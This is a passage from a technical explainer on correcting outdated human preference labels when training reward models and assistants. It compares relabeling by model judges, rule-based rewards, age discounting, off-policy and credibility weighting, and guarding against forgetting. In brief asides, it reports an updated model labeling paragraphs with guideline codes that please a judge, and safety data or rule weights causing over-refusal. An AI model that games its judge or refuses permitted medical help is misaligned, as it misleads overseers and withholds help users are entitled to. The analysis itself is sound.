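| Full TRACE | 70.7% | 70.2 | 27.3% |
| No sorting (every pair punished) | 58.1% | 70.2 | 24.6% |
| No weighting | 62.8% | 69.5 | 32.1% |
| No anchor on retained pairs | 71.5% | 64.1 | 29.8% |

Sorting raised agreement the most, by almost 13 points, and weighting added about 8. The anchor lowered agreement by slightly under a point but prevented a six-point loss of general knowledge. A company that updates an assistant without an anchor might see only the better agreement score and miss the loss of knowledge.

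The agreement figures are circular because GPT-4o both sorted the pairs and scored the answers. An assistant that had learned GPT-4o's misreadings of the guideline would get a high score for them. Some sample answers in the 2025 version suggest that training may also have encouraged answers that look compliant. In reply to a student who wants to hack a university's grading system, the updated model labels its paragraphs R1 to R4, the guideline's internal codes for its requirements. These codes mean nothing to a user but make compliance easy for a judge to see.

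People also compared the models, which gives a partial check on GPT-4o. For each prompt, they chose which of three anonymous answers best followed the new guideline. One answer came from TRACE, one from a model retrained with DPO on the full set of new labels, and one from U2A, an older method that only suppresses unwanted answers. On PKU-SafeRLHF, they preferred TRACE to U2A 81.8% of the time. The caption on the project page describes this as closing 81.8% of the gap between suppression and full relabeling, but the table above it lists the figure as a win rate over U2A.

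The retrained model beat U2A 87.1% of the time and TRACE 68.2% of the time. But its labels came from a program and a judge, so no experiment compared TRACE with relabeling by people. The 2025 version also describes applying TRACE in the opposite direction for this test, from the new guideline to the old one. The annotators judged answers by the new guideline, so it is unclear which change they were assessing.

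TRACE also lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, from 81.4 to 78.2, while retraining left it almost unchanged at 81.3. Wrapping a harmful request in a fictional story worked 27.3% of the time against TRACE's models and 11.3% against the retrained ones. TRACE makes most sense for a company that has to correct an assistant already in use and can't retrain it yet.

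### Removing a doubtful label or reversing it

A company that trains a reward model can use the sorting step by itself, reversing the inverted pairs and leaving out the punished ones. Comparing judges' verdicts with old labels is more common, and pairs where the two conflict can be either reversed or left out. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested both options with 13 methods of cleaning preference data. They cleaned four public datasets, trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each version, and scored the resulting models' answers with a separate reward model.

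The table gives the average scores for two ways of finding doubtful labels. The first counts a label as doubtful if GPT-4o scores the rejected answer higher than the chosen one. The second counts it as doubtful if more than half of six public reward models disagree with it.

| Dataset | No cleaning | GPT-4o, remove | GPT-4o, reverse | Six models, remove | Six models, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
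| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | 6.00 | 6.11 | 5.77 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.19 | 3.99 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.93 | 5.75 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 5.66 | 5.30 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing the doubtful pairs gave a higher average score than reversing their labels in 16 of 20 comparisons, which covered the five methods that came in both variants. Reversing GPT-4o's doubtful labels produced a worse assistant than no cleaning on all four datasets.

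Yeh and Li's explanation is similar to the false dichotomy problem. Reversing a label repairs a pair only if the rater picked the wrong answer, and many doubtful pairs have other faults. In 50 doubtful pairs from HelpSteer2, they found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Both answers to such prompts were usually generic or made up. Reversal caused the largest loss on PKU-SafeRLHF, where both answers in a pair can be harmful.

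They also argue that several judges catch such pairs better than one. A single judge facing two harmful answers must choose one, so it has about a 50% chance of agreeing with the old label and keeping the pair. They expect several judges to split their votes and remove it more often. But their rule removes a pair only if at least four of the six models oppose its label, which would happen 34% of the time if all six voted at random. The six models clearly worked better than GPT-4o, but there must be another reason, perhaps their greater accuracy on other pairs.

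A much larger project found that reversal helped. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million public preference pairs and trained reward models on 26 million of them. When they reversed pairs from the 14 million they had discarded and added them to the training data of their 8-billion-parameter model, its average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

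One likely reason for the difference is that Liu and colleagues trained reward models, which can learn from bad answers, while Yeh and Li trained assistants with DPO. With DPO, reversing the label on a pair of harmful answers teaches the assistant to write one of them. Liu and colleagues also had better evidence for their reversals because people had labeled part of the data.

The method has two stages. In the first, annotators carefully label a small set of pairs, and the system uses that set to test a reward model trained on labels from language models. It then searches the unlabeled data for pairs similar to the ones the reward model got wrong. Several language models label these new pairs, with similar human-labeled pairs in the prompt as examples. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, the best reward model checks the remaining millions of pairs. Labels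 that match its predictions are kept, and the other pairs go to the language models.

Most of the improvement came from the human labels. In a test of the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, which may be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Adding human-labeled examples to the language models' prompts raised the score by 0.9 points compared with using the models without them.

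Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points, while labels from annotators who also had a written guideline for each pair and could use search engines and other tools improved it by 3.2 points. The human labels in an old archive may therefore be weak simply because the annotators had few resources.

For batch 1, the company could have people label a few hundred medical pairs, then show the judge the ones most similar to each pair it labels. These examples should not come from the 500 pairs reserved for testing, because the judge would then be using the test answers to label the training data.

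### Labeling without a judge

If the archive records which model wrote each answer, the company could save even more money by skipping judging and assuming that the stronger model's answer is better. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested a similar rule in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They had 30 open models answer the same prompts and compared ways of choosing two answers for each prompt. For most methods, a language model rated the answers from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the answer with the higher average was preferred. One method skipped the ratings and always preferred a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's answer to that of a 0.6-billion-parameter one.

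| How the two answers were chosen | Gain from DPO training | Gain from reward model training |
|---|---|---|
| At random, then judged | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison, then judged | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Large Qwen model over small one, no judge | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| Largest plausible quality gap, then judged | 0.120 | 0.339 |

The gains are measured against the starting model before training, on four benchmarks for DPO and on RewardBench 2 for reward models. Labels assigned without a judge worked very well for DPO but poorly for reward models, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety, since the same two models wrote every pair. In an old archive, a reward model trained on such labels might mostly learn to recognize the newer model's style.

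The second row is relevant to a company that plans to send its least certain pairs to a judge. For reward models, this method's advantage over random choice was 0.019, just under the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. For DPO, it did worse than random choice. These experiments chose answers for new pairs, while relabeling starts with existing ones, so they don't rule out using uncertainty to find outdated labels. But they suggest that a judge is more useful where it can make a clear choice.

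### Scoring by rules instead of storing labels

An earlier OpenAI method avoids storing labels for safety questions. In Rule Based Rewards (2024), Mu and colleagues broke their guideline into short statements that a language model can check, such as that an answer contains an apology or judges the user. During reinforcement learning, a model checks each new answer against these statements. A simple formula turns the results into a score, and the system adds this to the score from a helpfulness reward model.

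When the guideline changes, developers edit the statements and refit the formula on a small set of examples, without having to relabel any old safety pairs. Mu and colleagues also describe a case in which safety data made up only 1% of a reward model's training set but still made the assistant refuse too often. By comparison, the reversed medical pairs in batch 1 make up 1.8% of the invented archive.

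Rules work best for properties a judge can check in one answer at a time, such as whether it refuses politely. They are less useful for choosing the clearer of two explanations, so the helpfulness reward model still needs preference pairs. The judge also has to check every answer during training, whereas a stored label can be reused without further checking. Someone also has to decide how much each rule counts, and if avoiding risky content gets too much weight, the assistant will refuse too often even when no label in the data is outdated.

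*Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* also scores answers by rules, but uses the scores to label preference pairs. GPT-4 wrote 400 safety rules, and the researchers kept the 100 that overlapped least. For each pair, a small model picks the five rules on which the two answers are likely to differ most, with some preference for rules relevant to the prompt. Llama 3 70B then rates both answers against these rules, and the answer with the higher average becomes the preferred one.

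The method selects the rules on which two answers differ most, because a rule both answers satisfy can't help to choose between them. But a large difference isn't always an important one. If two answers differ a lot in politeness and a little in the accuracy of a dose, the method may select the politeness rule and ignore the dose.

When the researchers used this method to relabel pairs from Anthropic's dataset, reward models trained on the new labels scored higher on a safety benchmark than models trained on the original human labels. The results below are for 5,000 pairs, with the four tests of refusing dangerous requests averaged into one score.

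| Prompts in the benchmark | Number | Human labels | Rule-based labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant should refuse | 490 | 89.8% | 95.8% |
| The assistant should answer | 250 | 94.0% | 89.6% |
| All | 740 | 91.2% | 93.7% |

The model trained on rule-based labels scored higher overall because two thirds of the benchmark's prompts call for a refusal. On harmless prompts that contain alarming words, the model trained on human labels did better, and the same was true with 1,000 and 2,000 pairs. It would also score higher overall if more than about 58% of the benchmark's prompts deserved an answer. Most medical questions deserve an answer, so a company that relabeled batch 1 with safety rules alone might bring back the refusals it wanted to remove.

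### The judge's taste and its version

Even an accurate judge changes what the labels represent. In the earlier example about length, 55% of raters preferred the longer answer. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to their votes gives the longer answer an advantage of ln(55/45), or 0.20 points. A judge that picked the longer answer 95% of the time would produce an advantage of 2.94 points. The judge agrees with the majority, but the assistant would learn from its labels that almost everyone wants long answers. Running the same judge several times wouldn't recover the disagreement of the other 45%.

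A company should use a model judge mainly where the guideline settles the question, and keep human votes for matters of taste. As with new human votes, it should store the judge's label beside the old one instead of replacing it.

Consistent errors are also more harmful than random ones. Suppose the judge gets 200 of the 4,000 medical pairs wrong, an error rate of 5%. Three human raters with independent errors do no better on average. But if the judge's 200 errors include every pair about children's doses, the reward model will learn the opposite of the guideline on that subject. The company couldn't tell this from an overall accuracy figure of 95%, so it needs to check accuracy by subject.

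The company can measure the judge's accuracy by comparing its labels with the majority of three human votes on a random sample of pairs. The human majority is itself wrong on 5.8% of pairs, so a judge with the same error rate would disagree with it on 2 × 0.058 × 0.942, or 11% of pairs, if their errors are independent. A disagreement rate of 11% is therefore no reason to reject the judge. A rate well below 11% could mean that the judge is more accurate than the human majority, or that both make the same mistakes.

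Judges also change over time because providers update and withdraw their models. A company that relabels batch 1 this year and batch 2 next year may therefore use two different judges under the same guideline. Both could be right on 90% of pairs and still disagree on as many as 20%, if their errors fall on different pairs. The change of judge would then add a new difference between the batches, unrelated to the guideline or the raters.

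A label from a model judge needs the same details recorded as any other label, plus the model's exact version, the full prompt and any examples in it. Before switching judges, the company can run the old and new ones on the same few hundred pairs and have people review the pairs where they disagree. Storing its own copy of an open model avoids unannounced updates, though that model may be a weaker judge.

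For batch 1's medical pairs, the company could have the judge sort all 4,000 and have people check 200 from each of the three groups. At three votes a pair, this takes 1,800 votes, compared with 12,000 to relabel everything by hand. If the judge and the human majority disagree on about 11% of the inverted pairs but 30% of the punished ones, the company can accept the new labels for the inverted pairs and leave the punished pairs out of training until people have relabeled them.

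## Giving older pairs less weight

Relabeling requires raters or a judge, and someone has to choose which pairs to send them. Weighting by age requires only the date of each label. Every pair stays in training, but older pairs affect the model less than newer ones. This method works well for changes that nobody can date or describe, such as a slow shift in taste. It works much less well for a new guideline, because a label's age is a poor substitute for knowing which rules the rater followed.

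### A discount factor for age

Son and colleagues call their method NS-DPO, short for non-stationary direct preference optimization. It starts from a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which an answer's score depends on the date:

$$P(A \succ B \text{ at time } t) = \sigma(r_{A,t} - r_{B,t})$$

Under the old medical guideline, for example, a refusal might have scored 1.76 points above careful help, so raters chose the refusal 85% of the time. Under the new guideline, careful help scores 1.76 points above the refusal. The ordinary formula fits one set of scores to both periods, so the scores end up somewhere in between.

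NS-DPO doesn't try to recover the scores for past dates. It fits only today's scores and treats each old label as weaker evidence about them. Its loss is the DPO loss of each pair, multiplied by a weight:

$$\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-1-t_i}\, L_i$$

Here $L_i$ is the DPO loss for pair $i$, $t_i$ is the time step in which a rater labeled it, $T$ is the current time step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Pairs from the latest step, $T-1$, have a weight of 1, pairs from the step before have a weight of $\gamma$, those from the step before that $\gamma^2$, and so on. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary DPO. The same weights can multiply a reward model's loss.

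For most of their language model experiments, Son and colleagues set the factor to 0.95. A pair's weight then halves every 13.5 steps (ln 0.5 / ln 0.95), falling to 8% of its original value after 50 steps and 0.6% after 99. If every step has the same number of pairs, the total weight is at most that of 20 steps of new pairs, 1/(1 − 0.95), however long the archive is. The newest 20 steps account for almost two thirds of that maximum.

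The decay factor means little without the length of the time step, which the company chooses. A factor of 0.95 per week halves a label's weight about every three months, while 0.95 per month halves it about every 13 months. The company should also rescale the weights so that they average 1, or the smaller total loss will slow training.

Down-weighting older pairs works only when newer pairs contradict them. If all of an archive's pairs about vaccines come from one old batch, down-weighting reduces their weights by the same factor, so the scores that fit them best stay the same.

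A sliding window is the abrupt version of this method. It gives full weight to the last *w* steps and none to anything older, which is the same as dropping old batches with a cutoff that moves forward over time. Son and colleagues call their version SW-DPO and use it for comparison.

*Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) also uses time decay in preference training, but only across the turns of a single conversation, so that what the user wants now outweighs what they wanted earlier. It doesn't address the age of the labels.

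### How much information the weighted pairs hold

Giving pairs unequal weights makes the estimates noisier, even though no pair leaves the dataset. The effective sample size measures this loss. It is the number of equally weighted pairs that would carry as much information as the weighted set:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the actual number of pairs if all the weights are equal, and 1 if one pair has all the weight. Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change it. The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average of independent, equally noisy labels, so it is only a rough guide for a neural network.

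With a decay factor of 0.95 per step and 100 equal steps, the effective sample size is about 38.5 steps. An archive of 10,000 pairs would give estimates about as precise as 3,850 equally weighted pairs. This loss of precision may be worthwhile if the standard has been changing, because more of the weight goes to labels closer to the current standard.

Raters' preference for longer answers in the invented archive shows the trade-off. Suppose 1% of the pairs compare a longer answer with a shorter one of equal quality. The longer answer was preferred by 55% of raters in batch 1, 52% in batch 2, 48% in batch 3 and 45% in batch 4. The company wants to know the current figure, 45%. It can weight the batches equally, halve the weight for each earlier batch (1 for batch 4, then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8), or use batch 4 alone.

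| Weighting | Average estimate | Error from old labels | Random error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All batches equally | 51.7% | 6.7 points | 1.6 points | 6.9 points |
| Halved per batch | 49.1% | 4.1 points | 2.0 points | 4.6 points |
| Batch 4 only | 45.0% | 0 points | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |

The random error is one standard error, and the combined error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. Equal weights lead to the wrong conclusion that most raters prefer longer answers. Halving the weights does slightly better than using batch 4 alone, which has only 100 pairs that compare answer lengths. With ten times as many of these pairs, batch 4's random error would fall to 1.6 points, and using it alone would be clearly best. Giving older pairs less weight is therefore most useful when the standard changes gradually and the newest batch is too small to use alone.

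### The factor that the theory recommends

Son and colleagues analyze the same trade-off mathematically. In their terms, learning error comes from having a limited number of noisy labels, and tracking error comes from labels that follow an older standard. A factor close to 1 raises the tracking error, while a small one raises the learning error because it leaves too little data.

Their main result limits the method's regret. Regret is the gap between the average score of the best possible assistant's answers and that of the trained assistant's answers, both judged by today's true scores. With high probability, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it is at most

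$$d\, B^{1/2}\, n^{-1/4}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $d$ is the number of features the model uses to score an answer, and $B$ is a limit on how far the true standard moved over the whole period. The standard is a list of $d$ numbers, one weight per feature. The movement is the distance between one step's list and the next, added up over all steps. The bound holds for the factor

$$\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B}{dT}}$$

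More total change calls for a smaller factor, and spreading the same change over more steps calls for a larger one.

A company would need 16 times as many pairs to halve the regret bound. When preferences don't change, four times as many are enough, because the usual bounds for this kind of learning shrink with $n^{-1/2}$. If the standard keeps moving at a steady rate, $B$ and $n$ both grow in proportion to the length of the archive. The bound then grows as the archive gets longer, so it doesn't guarantee any benefit from a longer history.

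The main obstacle to using the formula is that the company has to know $B$ in advance. The theory allows the standard to change in any way, suddenly or slowly, as long as the change stays within $B$. Relabeling a sample shows what share of preferences have reversed, but no simple rule converts that share into a distance between lists of feature weights.

All the quantities in the formula are available for Son and colleagues' toy experiment, which has eight features, 100 past time steps and a standard that moves a total distance of about 3.14. The formula gives a factor of 1 − √(3.14 / (8 × 101)), or 0.94. For Llama 2 7B, which represents text with 4,096 internal features, the same distance would give 0.997, and even the oldest pairs would keep three quarters of their weight. Distances in spaces of such different sizes aren't comparable, so a factor that works in a small model can't be carried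 over to a large one.

The proof also assumes that scores are a weighted sum of fixed features, that every time step has some data, and that neither the prompts nor the model that wrote the answers changes over time. It therefore covers changes in the labels but not changes in the prompts or answers.

### Tests on simulated changes

Son and colleagues simulate the changes in preference in all their experiments. The simplest experiment doesn't use a language model. Each prompt has 16 possible answers, each described by eight numbers. For the first 33 steps, the preferences depend on four of the numbers. Over the next 33, they shift gradually to the other four and stay there. Each step has 20 pairs, and the test uses 100 pairs from step 101.

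Ordinary DPO did worst, while NS-DPO and the sliding window ended at about the same accuracy. NS-DPO needed fewer training steps to get there, which Son and colleagues attribute to its continued use of the older pairs. It was also easier to tune, as its accuracy stayed above 80% for any factor from 0.5 to 0.97. Above 0.97, it began to resemble ordinary DPO. The window worked best at 33 steps, the length of the final stable period. A window of 10 steps gave similar accuracy but trained more slowly, and windows longer than 33 steps did worse because they included conflicting labels.

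A wide range of factors probably worked well because the problem is easy. With a factor of 0.5, the effective sample size is three steps, or about 60 pairs, which was apparently enough to learn eight numbers. A language model has far more to learn, so a factor that small could be much more harmful.

The language model experiments used Llama 2 7B, trained on pairs spread over 100 time steps. Accuracy here is how often the trained model ranked two held-out answers in the same order as the latest standard.

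The first of these experiments simulates a gradual change of opinion with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions on world affairs with each country's distribution of answers. The labels follow US opinion for the first third of the period, opinion in Germany, Japan or Brazil for the last third, and a changing blend of the two in between. Son and colleagues kept only answers whose popularity differed by at least 20 percentage points between the two countries, and trained on 10,000 pairs. NS-DPO's accuracy was above 60% for all three countries, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO, and the gap reached almost 10 points. Adding the time step to each prompt, which could in principle let the model learn a separate standard for each period, made little difference.

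The second experiment simulates a sudden change. Two reward models, PairRM and ArmoRM, stand in for old and new raters on 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. PairRM labels the pairs before the change, which comes at step 51, 66 or 81, and ArmoRM labels the rest. Son and colleagues also varied the share of pairs on which the models disagree, from 50% to 100%. When that share was high and the change came late, NS-DPO was up to 20 points more accurate than the methods without a discount.

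If ArmoRM takes over from PairRM at step 81, it supplies only 20% of the labels, but a discount factor of 0.95 gives those labels 65% of the weight. When the two models disagree on every pair, ordinary DPO therefore learns mostly PairRM's preferences, and NS-DPO learns mostly ArmoRM's.

When the two models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, NS-DPO only matched ordinary DPO, probably because the assistant can't easily tell which pairs the models judge differently. If the models disagree on half of the pairs, old labels are right half the time by the new standard, so they add noise but don't push the assistant consistently in the wrong direction. If the models disagree on 90%, old labels are usually wrong and do push it the wrong way.

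In the third experiment, the labeling standard changed from helpfulness to safety. Son and colleagues took 15,000 pairs from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's public dataset and labeled them with two of ArmoRM's scores, one for helpfulness and one for safety. When the standard changed suddenly, the two scores gave opposite labels to 70%, 80% or 90% of pairs. NS-DPO beat ordinary DPO each time, and the gap grew as the change moved closer to the present.

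In the gradual version, the labels follow the helpfulness score for the first third of the period, shift gradually to the safety score over the middle third, and follow the safety score for the last third. The paper's formula appears to run this shift backwards. As printed, it would make the labels jump to safety at step 33, drift back to helpfulness, and jump to safety again at step 66. NS-DPO was more than 10 points more accurate than ordinary DPO in this version, although the result depended on the factor.

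### How far the tests apply to a real archive

For the helpful-to-safe switch, Son and colleagues calculated the factor from the step at which the change happened, as 1 − ln(100) / (100 − change step). For a change at step 81 this gives 0.76, and labels from just before the change get less than 0.5% of full weight, which is almost the same as dropping everything before the change. The rule requires knowing when the change happened, and a company that knew this could simply drop the older labels.

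The simulated changes were also much larger than those researchers have measured in people. In the UltraFeedback experiment, at least half of all preferences reversed. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Chen and colleagues analyzed, the stronger model's share of decisive votes had a trend of 0.00 percentage points a month in 2024, with a standard error of 0.13, so a change of more than about 3 points over a year is unlikely. Even if some opposite changes canceled out, most of an archive's preferences on ordinary questions are unlikely to have reversed unless the company has rewritten its guideline.

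Son and colleagues also tested NS-DPO on data with no change over time. On UltraFeedback pairs all labeled by one reward model, it matched ordinary DPO, and they conclude that applying it does no harm when the change is too small to matter. The test used one dataset of 10,000 pairs covering many general subjects, so it doesn't show what happens to a subject with only a few hundred examples, where the loss of effective sample size is more likely to be noticeable.

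Age weighting also assumes that a later label is a better guide to what people want. That is true after a drug withdrawal, but not when people are inconsistent, as some participants in the kidney study *Moral Change or Noise?* probably were. If someone has a stable view and sometimes misjudges a pair, their later answers are no more accurate than their earlier ones, so the best estimate of that view is the average of all their answers. Halving the weight with each earlier session would leave five sessions with only as much information as 2.8 equally weighted ones.

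### Discounting the invented archive

Halving the weight per batch, as in the example about length, corresponds to a factor of 0.95 with batches about 13.5 time steps apart. The 10,000 medical pairs then have a total weight of

1,000 × 1 + 2,000 × 1/2 + 3,000 × 1/4 + 4,000 × 1/8 = 3,250.

The 1,760 pairs whose preference has reversed are all in batch 1, so they have a combined weight of 220. Their share of the medical weight falls from 17.6% to 6.8%.

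The 5,000 safety pairs have a total weight of 1,625, and their squared weights add up to 875, so their effective sample size is 1,625² / 875, or about 3,000. The blind sample showed no change in safety preferences, but the discount still raises the random error of anything estimated from these pairs by 29%.

The table compares several discounts with two ways of dropping data. The fourth column shows how often a reward model would predict that raters prefer careful help to a refusal. Individual raters would choose careful help 85% of the time.

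| Treatment | Weight of a batch 1 pair | Reversed pairs' share of medical weight | Predicted preference for careful help | Effective safety pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 1 | 17.6% | 57% | 5,000 |
| Factor of 0.7 per batch | 0.34 | 11.5% | 67% | 4,300 |
| Factor of 0.5 per batch | 0.13 | 6.8% | 74% | 3,000 |
| Factor of 0.25 per batch | 0.02 | 1.6% | 83% | 1,300 |
| Drop all of batch 1 | 0 | 0% | 85% | 3,000 |
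| Drop only batch 1's medical pairs | 0 if medical, otherwise 1 | 0% | 85% | 5,000 |

Halving the weight per batch loses as much information about safety as dropping batch 1, and it still leaves part of the old refusal rule. A factor of 0.25 nearly removes the rule but keeps only about a quarter of the information about safety. Discounting by batch can't avoid this tradeoff because it gives safety and medical pairs from batch 1 the same weight.

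A company can apply a discount to a single stratum. Halving the weight per batch for medical pairs alone would keep all the safety information, but the prediction for careful help would still be 74%. When a change has a known date and subject, dropping or relabeling the affected pairs works better than any discount. A discount in the general stratum would mostly discard information, because the share of reversed preferences in the blind sample couldn't be distinguished from zero. A discount makes sense for preferences such as answer length, when repeated measurements show a slow shift and the company can't tell which pairs it affects.

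### Weighting by what the current model would write

Age is also a rough proxy for input change. An old pair may contain answers that the current assistant would never write, or answers that it still writes often. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) measure input change directly in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. "Off-policy" means that the answers come from a different model than the one in training.

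The researchers wanted to correct a reward model that becomes inaccurate as the assistant moves away from the model that wrote the training answers. They show that more data of the same kind can't solve this problem. Even with unlimited pairs, training finds the reward model that is best on average for the old model's answers. Unless the reward model can represent human preferences perfectly, a different one is better for the current assistant's answers.

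The correction gives each pair the weight

$$w = \frac{p(y_w)\,p(y_l)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_w)\,p_{\text{old}}(y_l)}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the current assistant writes an answer and $p_{\text{old}}$ is the probability that the model behind the pair would have written it. If the current assistant is half as likely to write the preferred answer and a tenth as likely to write the rejected one, the pair's weight is 0.05. The pair about the blue sky would have a weight near zero at any age, because the current assistant almost never claims that the sky reflects the sea.

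Training alternates between the assistant and the reward model. After the assistant has trained for 100,000 generated answers, the researchers recalculate the weights and retrain the reward model without collecting new labels. The assistant then continues training with the new scores.

These weights vary enormously for long answers. If both answers have 100 tokens and every token has become 5% more likely, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. A few such pairs would dominate training. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise each weight to a small power, 0.001 in their main experiments. This reduces a weight of 17,000 to 1.01, so the pairs had almost equal weights.

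The experiments used small models, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. The table shows how often this reward model preferred the assistant's answer to a reference answer, after ordinary reinforcement learning and after three rounds of the corrected method.

| Task and assistant | Ordinary training | Corrected training |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
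| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Most of this gain may come from the method's other change, which is to the penalty that limits how far training moves the assistant. In each round, the penalty keeps the assistant close to its latest version rather than the original one. In a separate comparison with a single run per method, ordinary training reached 59.6%, and changing only the penalty reached 67.5%. Two rounds of the full method reached 68.6% and three rounds 71.7%. The weights therefore added between one and four points, while repeated runs of the same method differed by two or three. Larger powers, up to 0.03, also beat ordinary training but showed no clear pattern.

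A company with an old archive also has to know how likely the old model was to write each stored answer, so it needs either the saved model or a record of the probabilities. In the invented archive, batches 1 to 3 come from several earlier models, a case Ackermann and colleagues leave to future work. Weighted preference optimization, an older method, uses only the current assistant's probabilities. Ackermann and colleagues consider it reasonable when the old model is unavailable. In their tests it beat ordinary DPO in three of six comparisons and did worse in the other three.

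The weight also doesn't depend on the label. Its derivation assumes that prompts haven't changed and that people would still judge the same two answers the same way. If a batch 1 pair and a similar batch 2 pair each contain a refusal and a careful answer from the same old model, they would get about the same weight, even though their labels follow opposite rules. The method can reduce the influence of answers that models no longer write, but it can't resolve conflicts between labels.

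### Weighting by how credible a label looks

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, weight each label by the probability that it is correct. The calculation combines two figures. The first, $p$, is the probability that the labeled answer really is the better one, according to the model in training. The second, $\eta$, is the rater's reliability, the share of their labels that are correct. The weight is

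$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Suppose a rater is right 90% of the time. If the model gives each answer in a pair an equal chance of being better ($p$ = 0.5), the weight is 0.9. If the model gives the labeled answer a 20% chance of being better, the weight falls to 0.69. At 10%, the model's prediction and the rater's label offset each other and the weight is 0.5, and at 5% it is 0.32.

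Training then uses the label with weight $w$ and the opposite label with weight $1-w$, so a label with a weight of 0.32 counts as evidence for the answer the rater rejected. After each small group of pairs, the method moves each rater's estimated reliability towards the average weight of their latest labels. The model's predictions and the reliability estimates improve together, in a procedure called expectation-maximization.

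Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO by adding it to DPO and three related training methods, using Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Their main measure was the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with reference answers. All eight combinations of training method and model improved. DPO's win rate rose from 28.5% to 35.5% with Mistral and from 40.8% to 44.1% with Llama. Label smoothing, a simpler technique that treats every label as slightly uncertain, did better than RE-PO in two of the eight combinations.

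The datasets in those tests didn't identify raters, so the method estimated a single reliability for all labels. A further test used MultiPref, which has labels from 227 people and records who gave each one. The method raised DPO's win rate there from 28.8% to 31.8% with Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% with Llama. The results depend on the initial reliability the method assumes. With Mistral and DPO, starting at 0.9 gave the 35.5%, while starting at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 gave about 31%.

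RE-PO doesn't use dates, but it can reduce the influence of outdated labels if the model in training already favors answers that meet the current standard. Cao and colleagues warn that a badly misaligned starting model could give wrong labels high confidence. For example, suppose an assistant learned from batch 1 to refuse medical questions, and gives the refusal an 80% chance of being the better answer. With a reliability of 0.9, an outdated label for the refusal would have a weight of 0.97, and a correct new label for careful help only 0.69. If the assistant instead favored careful help 80% of the time, the two weights would be swapped. A company should therefore check the starting model on its medical test pairs before using RE-PO.

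The method can also count a minority preference as an error. When 45% of raters prefer the longer answer, RE-PO treats their labels as less credible and shifts training towards the majority. Some of the raters with low reliability in MultiPref may just have had different preferences.

The reliability estimates could be more useful if the company made a separate one for each combination of rater group, guideline version and stratum. In batch 1, 46% of the medical labels are wrong by the current standard, so their reliability is 54%. The batch-wide figure of 82% would hide this. If the model gives a label a 20% chance of being right, the label's weight is 0.23 at a reliability of 54%, so the method would train mostly on the opposite preference. At 82%, the weight would be 0.53. Cao and colleagues estimated reliability per rater and didn't test this variant, so a company would have to try it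 on held-out pairs first.

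## Updating a reward model on new data without losing the old

Dropping, relabeling and down-weighting all change the archive, and the company then trains a new reward model on the result. It could instead train its existing reward model a little further on batch 4 alone, using 10,000 pairs instead of 100,000. The danger is forgetting, in which training on newer data makes the model lose something it learned earlier.

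Forgetting happens because the same parameters produce the scores for every subject. Training on batch 4 changes those parameters to improve the scores on batch 4's pairs, and the loss does not measure any damage to scores on other pairs. Batch 4 has only 500 safety tests, so a reward model could lose much of what it learned from the other 4,500 without the loss rising noticeably.

*CPPO* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) measured this on summaries of Reddit posts. A 1.3-billion-parameter reward model was trained on about 52,000 human comparisons from a relationships forum, then on about 40,000 from 28 other categories, including books, travel and cooking. After the second round of training, the model's accuracy at picking the preferred summary on held-out relationship posts fell from 74.4% to 69.7%. Guessing gives 50%, so the model lost almost a fifth of its advantage over chance.

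### Three guards against forgetting

Replay mixes some old pairs into the new training data. The loss becomes

$$\sum_{i \in \text{new}} L_i + \lambda \sum_{j \in \text{replayed}} L_j$$

where $L$ is the Bradley-Terry loss of a pair and $\lambda$ sets how much the replayed pairs count. Each replayed pair pulls the reward model back towards its stored label.

A weight penalty discourages changes to the parameters that mattered most for the old data:

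$$\sum_{i \in \text{new}} L_i + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_k \Omega_k \,(\theta_k - \tilde\theta_k)^2$$

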